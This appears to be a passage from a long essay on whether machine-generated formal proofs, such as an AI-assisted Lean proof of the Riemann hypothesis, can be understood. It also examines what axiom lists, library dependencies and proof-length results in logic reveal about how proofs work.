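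Weatherall and Wolfson similarly argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have "epistemic value", and that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. In an earlier draft (Weatherall and Wolfson 2024), they give two reasons why correctness is not sufficient. The first is that a correct proof may establish something that interests nobody, but the Riemann hypothesis plainly does interest people. The second, which fits the case better, is that the value of proof lies in the work that leads up to it, such as finding good definitions and developing techniques, and not in the finished text.

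Weatherall and Wolfson also recall that in 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could tell us whether any mathematical statement is true. He thought it would doom mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while looking for proofs. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University agreed on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* that such an oracle would leave mathematicians unsatisfied. But a formal proof offers more than the oracle's yes or no, because people can take the proof apart and study it.

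Leonardo de Moura sees value in proofs that nobody understands yet. In interviews recorded before Alpöge's announcement, he was one of several people asked how they would feel about a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human could understand. According to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, de Moura described much the same checks that people later ran on Alpöge's code. If these checks gave good grounds for confidence, he would regard the result as a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Researchers could then work towards understanding it one part at a time.

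De Moura holds that confidence in a proof's correctness is very valuable and can come before understanding, but he doesn't claim that it can replace understanding. People who study a proof they know to be correct also don't have to worry that they will find a fatal gap.

Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison answered the same question differently. He said an unreadable Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 20 billion tokens long (tokens are the small chunks of text that language models process), would not be a proof for him. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that he does mathematics to understand, so he would want to ask the AI how it had solved the problem.

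None of this contradicts de Moura. The two sides could agree on all the facts about Alpöge's code, and whether to call it a "proof" without qualification would then be mostly a choice of words. That choice still matters in practice, because people use the word when they decide what to publish and whom to credit.

### Badly explained, or too complex for a lifetime?

In the same set of interviews, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave two reasons why people might not understand a proof. It may be badly explained, or it may be too complex to get through in a lifetime. He thought many mathematicians would try to decipher a proof if it could be understood, and that AI could help them. A proof too complex for anyone to get through would be worth less to them, because it would make them more confident of something they already believed but would not change their lives as mathematicians very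 much.

In October 2026 OpenAI released a 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł said a few weeks later that he had summarized the argument in half a page.

At the other end is a 2016 computer proof about coloring numbers. It showed that however we color the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers of the same color will satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, and Yu and Jia report that a modern computing cluster needs about two days to check it.

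A proof's length does not determine which kind it is. A long text may have a short idea behind it, as in Radziwiłł's case. Even the 200-terabyte proof has a short description: the computer divided the possible colorings into a vast number of cases and showed that each one fails. Anyone can understand that, but it doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825. So to judge whether a proof is too complex for a lifetime, we should ask how much is left to work through after somebody has given the best available explanation.

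That is hard to know in advance. Yu and Jia suggest that AI-generated proofs may resist summary because they often have little discernible structure, but they offer this as plausible and don't measure it. Alpöge's admission that much of his code is unnecessary suggests that bad explanation was at least part of the trouble with the Riemann proof. (Whether some theorems have only enormous proofs is a question for mathematical logic.)

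Requiring that one person be able to understand a proof within a lifetime is also strict. A single reader could not understand the whole classification of finite simple groups, but a community has divided the work, and its members can explain their parts to one another. If a proof would take one person 500 years to understand, a hundred people might understand it in five, if it divides into parts that they can understand separately.

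### The insight around a human proof

A machine-generated proof can be short and clear and pass every test of correctness, yet lack what Tao calls the "penumbra" of insight that people gain when they search for a proof. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on the forum for Lean users, he wrote that they try different strategies, compare their ideas with earlier work and learn from failed attempts. Most of what they gain stays with them as skill and experience, but some of it reaches readers, for instance through the order in which they present the argument or a change they make to the usual notation.

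In the same thread, Joseph Myers gave an example from library building. An AI system might write a thousand proofs from awkward definitions, and tidy up each proof, without ever complaining about the definitions. A person would get annoyed, which would be a useful sign that somebody should change them.

Another participant, Eric Vergo, replied that AI systems can leave a fuller record than people do. A language model working with Lean produces drafts, error messages and notes on its reasoning, and its users can store all of them, whereas people forget things and erase their blackboards. Tao agreed to some extent. In his work with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for mathematical constructions, he had found the record of intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow objected that a record of every misstep would make the argument harder to follow.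 Human authors also choose which failures the reader should hear about.

Alpöge's four-page note gave readers a little of this by naming the older method behind the proof and the idea that made it work. That was not enough for Tao, who, according to The New Indian Express, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from what Alpöge and Claude did and compared it to strip-mining a landscape.

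Tao's point is about what mathematicians gain while looking for a proof, and studying the finished text later may not recover all of it. His point does not give another definition of understanding a proof, because a reader who had only the text could understand it equally well whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Tests of understanding

These tests apply to any proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. People understand a proof to the extent that they can:

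1. Explain any step that somebody picks at random, including which earlier results it uses.
2. Outline the argument from memory and say which steps do the main work.
3. Say where the proof uses each hypothesis, and give an example of what can go wrong without it.
4. Repair the argument after somebody has removed a lemma.
5. Use the method on a related problem, or explain in advance why it will not work there.
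6. Teach the proof to another competent person, who can then pass the other five tests.

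## How much do the listed axioms and library results say about how a proof works?

A theorem in Mathlib may depend on all, some or none of Lean's three standard axioms, so there are eight possible axiom lists. A list therefore gives at most three bits of information about a proof, as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions.

In *Examples of distinct "axiom sets"*, a thread on the forum for Lean users, Colboubrani (2025) tried to find a theorem for each possible list of axioms. The thread includes three proofs that 1 + 1 = 2. One has Lean calculate both sides and uses no axioms. Another uses the tactic `norm_num` and depends on `propext`, and the third uses `native_decide` and depends on an axiom about compiled code. So two proofs of the same theorem can have different axiom lists just because they use different tactics.

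The eight possible lists are not equally common, so a list carries less than the full three bits. Most serious results in Lean depend on all three axioms, as Naskrecki's calculator project did. Project Navi's *Axiom Dashboard* reports the same three for all 42 declarations in a project on dynamical systems. It exaggerates in describing them as infrastructure that every nontrivial Lean proof uses, but anyone who guesses that an advanced theorem depends on all three will usually be right, and so learns little from seeing the list.

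Metamath's axiom lists can be longer. Wheeler (2025), *Size of Metamath/set.mm*, counts 124 axioms in Metamath's main library, set.mm, but calls the number misleadingly large. For example, the library proves that 1 is a complex number and then restates this as an axiom, so that later proofs don't depend on how the library constructed the number 1. A longer list may therefore reflect only a decision about where to stop tracing a proof's dependencies.

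### How often proofs use choice

The widest set of figures comes from Gonzalez (2026), *gonzalgo*, a software tool with an index dated August 2026:

| Library | Theorems | Share that depend on choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 437,429 | 66.62% |
| Std (Lean's standard library) | 34,510 | 56.66% |
| Batteries | 5,249 | 32.63% |
| Lean core | 45,051 | 23.91% |
| set.mm (Metamath) | 47,621 | 1.22% |

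These are one author's self-published figures, so they need some checking. The method is sound in outline. The tool builds the dependency graph of a whole library and finds every theorem that depends on the axiom, directly or indirectly. Some versions of Lean return nothing when a program asks for a theorem's proof in the obvious way, which makes a library appear to use fewer axioms than it does. Gonzalez's tool rejects data with this fault.

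Gonzalez gives a second figure for Mathlib, in which 61.0% of 532,605 theorems use choice. This count apparently includes the libraries that Mathlib imports. It is consistent with the table, whose four Lean libraries have 522,239 theorems in total, about 62% of which use choice.

Other people's counts differ more. *Make mathlib less dependent on choice* (Brasca, 2026) reports that 387,254 declarations, or roughly 55%, use choice, counting definitions as well as theorems. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) finds it in only 36% of 471,260 declarations, but in 74% of the 42,355 theorems whose proofs have between 2 and 200 tactic steps. Very short proofs use choice less often, which explains the difference between Mendoza-Smith's two figures but not why 36% is so far below Brasca's 55%. The counts do support the conclusion that most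 of Mathlib's theorems depend on choice, as do most proofs that aren't very short.

We learn more from finding the axiom of choice on a theorem's list when fewer theorems in the library depend on it. By the table's figures, finding it gives us about 0.6 bits of information for a theorem in Mathlib and more than 6 bits for one in set.mm. An argument by cases doesn't put choice on the list in set.mm, so the few hundred theorems that list it are more likely than those in Mathlib to use it for something specific.

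### Which axioms a theorem needs

We learn much more from axioms when we work out which ones a theorem needs. This is the aim of reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that Harvey Friedman started in the 1970s. An ordinary proof shows that certain axioms are enough to prove a theorem. Reverse mathematicians also assume the theorem and try to prove those axioms from it.

The method has three steps:

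1. Choose a base system that is too weak to prove the theorem. The usual one guarantees, roughly speaking, only those sets whose members a computer program could identify.
2. Add an axiom to the base system and prove the theorem.
3. Remove the axiom, add the theorem in its place, and prove the axiom.

If the second and third steps both succeed, the axiom and the theorem are equivalent over the base system, so no weaker axiom would be enough to prove the theorem.

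If a sequence of numbers never decreases and never exceeds some fixed bound, it has a limit. For example, the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … has the limit 1. The axiom matching this theorem is that for every infinite list of whole numbers, there is a set that contains exactly the numbers on the list.

The base system can't prove the axiom, even though it sounds trivial. Suppose we number all computer programs, run them side by side, and list the number of each one when it halts. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every number, whether it will ever appear on the list.

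To prove the theorem from the axiom, we list every fraction that is smaller than some term of the sequence. The axiom supplies the set of these fractions, and the limit is the smallest number that none of them exceeds.

The other direction starts with any infinite list of whole numbers without repeats. Adding 1/2^k for each number k in turn gives a running total that never decreases and never exceeds 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. By the theorem, this total has a limit.

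We can use the limit to check whether a number such as 3 is on the list. We go along the list until the total is less than 1/8 below the limit. If 3 has not appeared by then, it never will, because it would add 1/8 and take the total past the limit. The same method works for every other number, so we can now form, in the base system, the set whose existence the axiom guarantees.

This result shows that no proof of the theorem can simply be a recipe for calculating the limit from the terms of the sequence, because for Turing's list the recipe would do something that no program can do. Axioms also affect which theorems hold. The nLab's *effects of foundations on core mathematics* collects examples that are true under some axioms and false under others.

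An axiom list from Lean doesn't give us this kind of knowledge, because it shows only that certain axioms are enough to prove the theorem. Nobody has tried to derive those axioms from the theorem. Lean's logic is also too strong for the distinction in the example to appear. In Lean we can define the set of numbers on a list by the condition "appears somewhere on the list" without using any axiom, so the principle that the theorem needs would never appear on the axiom list.

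Even reverse mathematics gives only a coarse classification. Most ordinary theorems studied this way are either provable in the base system or equivalent to one of four stronger systems. There are many exceptions, but for a theorem that fits the pattern, knowing which of the five systems it belongs to provides little more than two bits of information. The insight in the example came from the running-total argument.

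According to Lang (2018), Metamath's iset.mm library is meant to show how many theorems in its set.mm library also follow from intuitionistic logic, which omits excluded middle. In 2025 Wheeler counted 14,462 proofs in iset.mm and 45,488 in set.mm. We can't conclude that the other two thirds need excluded middle, since people may not have tried to prove them without it yet.

### Algorithms and bounds

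A proof that uses neither choice nor excluded middle can give us an algorithm or formula for an object, as well as showing that the object exists. Imperial College London's *The axiom of choice* explains that choice supplies an object without an algorithm or formula for it. Excluded middle can have a similar effect.

A well-known example is the proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. If √2^√2 is rational, let a = b = √2. If it is irrational, let a = √2^√2 and b = √2, so that a^b = √2^2 = 2. One of these two pairs must have the property, but we can't tell from the proof which one does.

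A constructive proof that a^b can be rational when a and b are both irrational has to give such a pair, for example a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, where a^b = 3. So if a Lean proof that something exists does not have `Classical.choice` on its axiom list, people can in principle turn the proof into a method for finding that thing. But a program with `Classical.choice` on its list can still calculate its answer, as the toy program `nextOdd` does.

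Classical proofs can contain numerical information too. In the 1950s the logician Georg Kreisel asked what we learn from a proof beyond the fact that its theorem is true. Ulrich Kohlenbach and others later developed proof mining, a systematic way to extract bounds and algorithms from proofs that seem to provide none.

The theorem about sequences shows what such a bound can look like. If every term lies between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that the terms eventually settle down. There is no general bound on when, since a sequence can stay at 0 for a billion terms and then jump to 1. But we can get a bound if we ask only for a number n such that the sequence rises by less than 1/10 between term n and term 2n.

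We can divide the first 2,048 terms into eleven stretches, from term 1 to term 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8, and so on up to 1,024 to 2,048. If the sequence rose by at least 1/10 over every stretch, it would rise by at least 1.1 altogether, which is impossible because its terms all lie between 0 and 1. So it rises by less than 1/10 over at least one stretch, and we never have to look beyond term 2,048 to find it, whatever the sequence is. Terence Tao calls the general version of this result the finite convergence principle.

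For harder theorems, logicians have proved general results guaranteeing that a bound can be extracted if the conclusion has the right form and the proof uses only certain principles. These results are probably the best support for the view that we can learn how a proof works from its axioms, because someone who knows which principles a proof uses can know that it contains a bound before anybody has found one.

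People still have to work through the proof to find the bound, and two proofs from the same axioms can give different bounds. Lean's list is also a poor guide to whether the general results apply, because those results treat excluded middle and the various forms of choice differently, while Lean lists them all as `Classical.choice`.

### Choice that the proof doesn't need

Readers often learn nothing about how a proof works from seeing choice among its listed axioms. According to Gonzalez, 324,808 theorems in the larger count for Mathlib depend on choice, but only 144 refer to it directly, and the rest inherit it.

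If a theorem's statement mentions something that Lean defines using the axiom of choice, choice will be on the theorem's list of axioms however anyone proves it. This is true of 255,237 of the 324,808 theorems, almost four in five. The remaining 69,571 have statements free of choice.

Some theorems whose statements don't depend on the axiom of choice have proofs that use it for no mathematical reason. For example, `omega`, a tactic for routine arithmetic with whole numbers, brought choice into the proof that a − b = 0 exactly when a ≤ b in `Nat`, where subtraction stops at 0. Gonzalez traced 276 declarations' dependence on choice to this tactic. After the use of choice in the proof objects was replaced with an ordinary calculation, the kernel confirmed that 275 declarations were choice-free.

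Brasca had a similar experience while trying to keep choice out of a geometry project. A change that added 18 lines to Lean's core library and deleted 7, along with a one-line change to Mathlib, removed choice from the axiom lists of 1,296 declarations. Brasca described the changes as mathematically trivial, and the proofs still worked in almost the same way.

There is some evidence that axiom lists do reflect how proofs work, because proofs that list choice look somewhat different on average from those that don't. Mendoza-Smith trained a small neural network on the sequences of tactics in choice-free proofs, then measured how unusual other proofs looked by comparison. When one proof that used choice and one that didn't were picked at random, the proof with choice was rated more unusual 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

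The difference depends on how many steps separate the proof from the axiom. When the proof reached `Classical.choice` through only one other result, the figure was 85%. For proofs at least nine steps away, it was 51%, which is no better than guessing. Only about 12% of the proofs that used choice were in the first group. The axiom list doesn't show the distance, so a reader can't tell from it whether a proof uses classical reasoning itself or relies on a remote lemma that does.

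Mendoza-Smith also tried `aesop`, a tactic that searches for proofs automatically, on 251 theorems. It proved 10 of the 50 whose Mathlib proofs were choice-free, but only 3 of the other 201. This large gap may come from the particular rules `aesop` uses, and Mendoza-Smith does not claim to have ruled this out.

The axiom list also doesn't distinguish full choice from excluded middle. In the discussion Brasca started, Edward van de Meent suggested looking for `Classical.em` among the results the proof uses. This would work in most cases, but it requires the list of library results as well as the axiom list.

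### What library results add

A list of library results can carry far more information than a list of axioms. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted a graph of the library with 308,129 declarations and 8,436,366 links, so the average declaration refers directly to about 27 others. There are around 2^399 ways to choose 27 names from 308,129. Such a list could therefore carry up to about 400 bits, compared with three bits for the axioms, although most of those combinations would never occur in a real proof.

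Some of this information is what a mathematician would want. The prime number theorem gives the approximate number of primes up to any large number. The first proofs, in 1896, used complex analysis, and many mathematicians doubted that the theorem could be proved without it. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published proofs that didn't use it. Jeremy Avigad and his colleagues have since formalized Selberg's proof in Isabelle, and John Harrison has formalized a complex-analytic proof in HOL Light, another proof assistant.

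An axiom list wouldn't help tell these two formal proofs apart, since both systems provide classical logic and choice. The library results would distinguish them, because Harrison's proof depends on theorems about integrals of complex functions and Selberg's doesn't. Someone could learn this important difference without reading either proof.

Most entries on such a list are less interesting because Lean inserts them automatically. By Li and colleagues' count, this accounts for 74.2% of the links in the graph. If an author writes `a + 0 = a`, for example, Lean adds references to the definitions of `+` and `0` for this type of number. An average declaration has 27 links, of which a person wrote about seven.

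We also can't find the important results by counting how many others use them. The second most used declaration in the graph is `Eq.refl`, the fact that everything equals itself, with 69,580 uses. The Chinese remainder theorem, a standard tool of number theory, is not in the top hundred. Li and colleagues conclude that a high rank reflects technical usefulness more than mathematical depth.

A list of the library results a proof uses can also leave out the proof's new idea. The Riemann proof "depends directly only on Mathlib", according to the joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If we list the library results it uses and stop at Mathlib, we get only what mathematicians knew before the proof existed.

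In Alpöge's account, the decisive idea was the long chain of theta lifts. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), the argument has to bound a certain sum over primes, and the number of lifts in the chain is about the square root of the size of that sum. The lemmas for this are presumably in the archive itself, so no list of Mathlib results would include them. An expert might guess from such a list which areas of mathematics the proof uses, but probably not that it combines them in this way.

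### Two proofs with the same ingredients

A complete list of the axioms and library results a proof uses can still leave out what makes the proof worth reading. Here are two proofs that the whole numbers from 1 to 6 add up to 21.

```
First proof                      Second proof

  1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6            1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6
= (1 + 6) + (2 + 5) + (3 + 4)    = (4 + 1) + (6 + 2) + (3 + 5)
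= 7 + 7 + 7                      = 5 + 8 + 8
= 21                             = 21
```

Both proofs rearrange the numbers into three pairs, add each pair, and add the results. In Lean, an author could justify both rearrangements with the same two library results, `Nat.add_comm` (we can add two numbers in either order) and `Nat.add_assoc` (we can group additions as we like), and leave the small sums to the kernel. The two proofs would then have the same list of library results and, because they could only inherit axioms from those results, the same list of axioms.

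The first proof shows why the total is 21 by pairing the smallest number with the largest, the second smallest with the second largest, and so on, so that every pair has the same sum. A reader who notices this can add the numbers from 1 to 100 in their head, because they form 50 pairs that each sum to 101, for a total of 5,050. The reader can also see how to add 3 + 5 + 7 + 9, or any other evenly spaced numbers.

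The second proof is also correct and has the same number of lines, but its pairs follow no pattern. A reader could check it and still not know how to start on the numbers from 1 to 100. Of the tests of understanding in the previous section, the two proofs differ most on whether a reader can use the method on a related problem.

Anyone can add six numbers without needing an explanation, and using such an easy example makes it harder for the lists to fail. If readers can't use them to tell a good proof from a pointless one when both have four lines, there is no reason to expect that they can when the proofs have millions.

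### Graphs that include a proof's own lemmas

So far the lists have covered only axioms and results already in a library. We could also list every lemma the proof introduces and record which lemmas use which. This would restore some of the order that a list leaves out, because a lemma must come after the ones it depends on.

Readers can use such a graph to answer some questions about a proof. For the six-color proof in the previous section, it would show that the proof uses flatness only in the lemma about five neighbors, so a reader adapting the proof to a doughnut would know which lemma to replace. In a longer proof, readers could use the graph to find bottlenecks, which are lemmas that lie on every path from the main theorem to some large part of the argument.

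Gonzalez's tool has a command, `why`, that traces an unwelcome axiom by finding the shortest path to it from a theorem. The command also marks whether each link comes from a statement or a proof. For a Mathlib theorem called `Int.mem_box`, the path has two intermediate steps. One is `Classical.propDecidable`, which uses choice to treat any proposition as if a program could decide it. The other is `Int.mem_box._proof_1_5`, a fragment that Lean split off and named automatically. The path shows how the theorem comes to depend on choice, but a reader can't tell from the fragment's name what the fragment is for.

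The graph still wouldn't distinguish the two proofs that the numbers from 1 to 6 add up to 21. If each proof had one lemma for the rearrangement and another for the sums of the pairs, the two graphs would have the same shape. We would have to read the lemmas to see that one proof reaches 7 + 7 + 7 and the other reaches 5 + 8 + 8.

A graph might still be good at finding the steps of a long proof that a reader should look at first. No published study seems to have tested this, for example by comparing the bottlenecks in a well-understood proof with the steps that experts regard as central. Li and colleagues studied the library as a whole, and their findings suggest that a search for central steps would keep returning facts like `Eq.refl` unless it removed the links that Lean inserts automatically. In a small example about lists, the human-written plan had four results, and the graph extracted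 from the Lean code had seven.

Anyone with a large enough computer could have extracted the full graph of the Riemann proof as soon as it was released, since the published files contain every link. But in early December the number theorist James Maynard noted that no human fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Only two weeks had passed since the release, so this is weak evidence about what people could eventually learn from the graph.

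Li and colleagues point out that mathematicians also rely on connections that no proof assistant records, such as the motivation for a definition, an instructive counterexample, or an analogy with another subject. They propose extracting these from the prose of textbooks and papers and adding them to the graph. That could work well for theorems that people have taught for decades, but for the Riemann proof the main source would be Alpöge's four-page note.

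## Can every theorem be given an unintelligible proof, and does every theorem have an intelligible one?

Even `swap_and`, the theorem that if p and q both hold then q and p both hold, has checked proofs that nobody would want to read. We can make them by adding detours to the one-line proof.

### Adding detours

The crudest way to lengthen a proof is to add lemmas that it never uses. A program can easily remove these by following the dependency graph down from the main theorem and deleting every lemma it doesn't reach. An added lemma remains only if a later step in the proof depends on it.

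Let S be any theorem, and let R be any statement that we can either prove or disprove. Instead of proving S directly, we prove two lemmas, "S or R" and "S or not R". Together they imply S. By the first lemma, either S holds, in which case we are done, or R holds. If R holds then "not R" is false, so the second lemma gives us S. In Lean, the rule looks like this:

```
theorem detour (S R : Prop) (a : S ∨ R) (b : S ∨ ¬R) : S :=
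  match a, b with
  | .inl s, _ => s
  | .inr _, .inl s => s
  | .inr r, .inr notR => absurd r notR
```

`∨` means "or" and `¬` means "not". The last three lines cover the possible cases. `inl` marks the left half of an "or" and `inr` marks the right half.

Let S be the statement of `swap_and`, and let R be "91 is prime". R is false, since 91 = 7 × 13, so to prove "S or 91 is prime" we have to prove S in the usual way. To prove "S or 91 is not prime", we only need the factorization. Deleting either lemma makes the final step fail.

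Each lemma is itself a theorem, so we can split it in the same way, with a new statement in place of R. After twenty rounds there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 lemmas at the bottom, and only one of them has to contain the original proof. The others can rest on irrelevant facts, such as 91 = 7 × 13. We can prove these facts by direct calculation without any axioms, so the padded proof has the same axiom list as the original.

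A reader who knew the trick could search for the one lemma that matters. We could prevent this by mixing many tricks chosen at random. So every theorem seems to have a checked proof that is unintelligible as it stands. But this doesn't make the theorem harder to understand, because a reader can throw away the million lemmas and prove `swap_and` in one line.

### Removing lemmas

A program can remove these detours by examining the proofs of the lemmas. It checks which half of each "or" the proof established, finds the proof of S, and uses that directly. This is a simple case of cut elimination, where a cut is a step that combines a proof of a lemma with a proof that uses the lemma.

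In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen showed how to remove the cuts from any proof in first-order logic. (In first-order logic, "for all" can range over objects such as numbers, but not over all collections of them.) Carbone and Semmes, in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens*, recommend telling mathematicians that they can make proofs without lemmas and watching how they react.

Every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the theorem, except that particular terms may replace variables. A cut-free proof of `swap_and` couldn't mention prime numbers, for example. But cut elimination doesn't always make a proof easier to understand, because it removes useful lemmas along with pointless ones and can make the proof far longer.

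Some of the extra length comes from repetition. In the earlier chain of thirty theorems, the basic lemma at the bottom would appear over a billion times if we copied out each proof wherever it was used. Definitions also save space by avoiding repetition. The French mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki thought that their definition of the number 1 would take tens of thousands of symbols without abbreviations. Mathias (2002) showed in *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929* that it takes the number of symbols given in the title.

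General lemmas can save much more than this. Suppose that 0 has some property I, and that whenever a number x has it, so does x + 1. We want to prove that 65,536 has the property. The obvious proof takes 65,536 steps, but we can do better by defining a new property:

J(x) means that for every y, if y has property I, then so does y + 2^x.

We can prove three facts about J:

- J holds for 0, because 2^0 = 1 and we already know that we can add 1.
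- If J holds for x, it also holds for x + 1, because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x+1).
- If J holds for x, then 2^x has property I, because we can start from y = 0.

The first two facts show that J, like I, holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next. So we can define a third property from J as we defined J from I, and continue in the same way. With five new properties, counting J, the last one holds for 0, so the one before it holds for 2^0 = 1, and the ones before that hold for 2, 4 and 16. J is the one that holds for 16, so I holds for 2^16 = 65,536. Adding a sixth property takes only a few more lines and gets us to 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

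A proof without cuts can't do this, because J is not part of the theorem. It can only apply the step from x to x + 1 to particular numbers, and it has to do so for every number below 2^65,536. If it left out the step from 40 to 41, everything it did use would also be true of the property "is at most 40". But 2^65,536 doesn't have that property, so the proof couldn't be valid.

This example follows a proof in Pudlak's *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998). Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov had obtained results of this kind in 1979. Pudlak gives a series of theorems in which the nth has an ordinary proof no longer than some fixed polynomial in n. Without cuts, a proof of the nth theorem needs at least as many lines as a tower of n twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), which for n = 5 is 2^65,536.

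Carbone and Semmes suggest that we can understand some statements only if we use cuts. If so, a program cannot make proofs intelligible just by removing every cut.

### Short theorems without short proofs

In any system like Lean, some short theorems have no reasonably short proof, whichever lemmas we choose. The argument assumes only that a program can check proofs in the system and that the system is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every statement, whether it is a theorem. Both assumptions hold for Lean's logic, standard set theory and ordinary arithmetic, as long as these systems are consistent.

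Suppose there were a computable function b such that every theorem with n symbols had a proof with at most b(n) symbols. We could then write the following program:

1. Count the symbols in a given statement, and calculate b(n).
2. Write out every possible text of up to b(n) symbols.
3. Run the proof checker on each one.
4. If one of the texts is a proof of the statement, answer "theorem". Otherwise, answer "not a theorem".

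The program might take longer than the age of the universe, but it would always finish with the right answer. This contradicts the assumption that the system is undecidable, so no such function b exists.

In particular, a tower of n twos is a computable function of n, so there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof is longer than a tower of n twos, where n is the number of symbols in the theorem. Better lemmas can't bring these proofs below that length, because the argument covers every proof in the system.

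The argument doesn't identify any of these theorems, but we can construct a similar one. Peano arithmetic is the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. Using a method due to Kurt Gödel, we can write a sentence in it that amounts to "This sentence has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than 10^(10^100) symbols."

If the sentence did have such a proof, Peano arithmetic could also refute the sentence by checking that proof, and so would be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. It can also be proved in Peano arithmetic, by going through every shorter text and checking that it isn't a proof of the sentence. Since the sentence is true, every proof of it has at least 10^(10^100) symbols.

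*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) describes a related method, in which the sentence states that a system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than some enormous length.

Nobody could ever write out the proof in Peano arithmetic, but we needed only a few lines to see why the sentence is true. We could do this because we assumed that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. If we add this assumption as an axiom, the sentence has a short proof.

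### Speed-up

Gödel pointed out in 1936 that proofs can become much shorter in a stronger system. He considered a series of systems for arithmetic. The first deals with numbers, the next also deals with sets of numbers, the one after that also deals with sets of such sets, and so on. His speed-up theorem is that, for any computable function g, there are statements provable in both one system and the next whose shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than g(k), where k is the length of the shortest proof in the stronger one.

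Gödel measured the length of a proof by its number of steps, and he never published a proof of his theorem. According to Buss, others later proved the theorem for length measured in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps.

The best-known concrete example comes from the logician George Boolos. Boolos (1987), in *A curious inference*, considered five premises about a function f and a property D. If we read them as being about the positive whole numbers, they are:

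1. For every n, f(n, 1) = 2.
2. For every x, f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2.
3. For every n and x, f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. This is obvious once we understand the premises, since premises 4 and 5 imply that every positive whole number has the property.

The function grows extremely fast. The first two premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x. The third then makes f(2, x) equal to 2^x and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos. f(4, 3) is 65,536, f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

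The conclusion follows from the premises in first-order logic. But Ketland (2025) explains in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* that Boolos showed any derivation in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, even if it uses lemmas. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) say in *Who Finds the Short Proof?* that without cuts, the number of steps is comparable to f(5, 5).

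In second-order logic, where we can also talk about all collections of objects, there is a proof of about a page. Call a collection inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the collection of everything that belongs to every inductive collection. The proof then goes as follows:

1. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive collection, so everything in N has property D.
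2. If x and y are in N, so is f(x, y). We prove this by induction on x and, for each x, by induction on y, using the first three premises.
3. The number 5 is in N. So f(5, 5) is in N too, and therefore has property D.

Ketland turned a proof of this kind into fourteen lemmas, each of which Isabelle verifies quickly. Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to programs that search for proofs. The programs couldn't solve it unaided, but when the researchers supplied two definitions, including that of an inductive collection, several programs found the necessary lemmas and a short proof.

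The definition of N makes Boolos's proof short, but the definition wouldn't appear on the proof's axiom list in Lean. Lean's basic rules let us define N without axioms, so that list can be empty.

### What a strict filter can cost

If stronger axioms can shorten proofs, forbidding axioms can lengthen them. Pudlak gives a theorem by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski that shows how general this is.

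Let T be a system of approved axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and let A be an axiom that a filter forbids. Suppose T doesn't imply A. Consider statements of the form "if A is false, then B", for various statements B.

If we may use A, every statement of the form "if A is false, then B" has a proof of a few lines, because A is true and the condition is never met. If we may not use A, proving the statement amounts to deriving B from T together with the negation of A. If there were a computable limit on how much longer the proofs without A could be, we could determine which statements follow from T and the negation of A by searching through all texts up to that limit. But that system is undecidable, so there can't be such a limit.

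A filter that forbids A therefore rules out the theorems that need A and also lengthens the proofs of some theorems that don't. For these theorems, no computable function of the length of a proof that uses A bounds the length of the shortest proof without it. The same is true of a constructivist's filter that forbids excluded middle, provided that the remaining rules are consistent with its negation.

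So making a proof easier to audit can make it harder to read. A proof restricted to a short list of axioms may be impossible to follow, when a longer list would have allowed a one-page proof.

People already run into milder versions of the problem. Mian and Siddique needed thousands of certificates because their filter ruled out `native_decide`. But a stricter filter doesn't always require very different proofs. When Brasca removed choice from many axiom lists in Lean, the proofs hardly changed.

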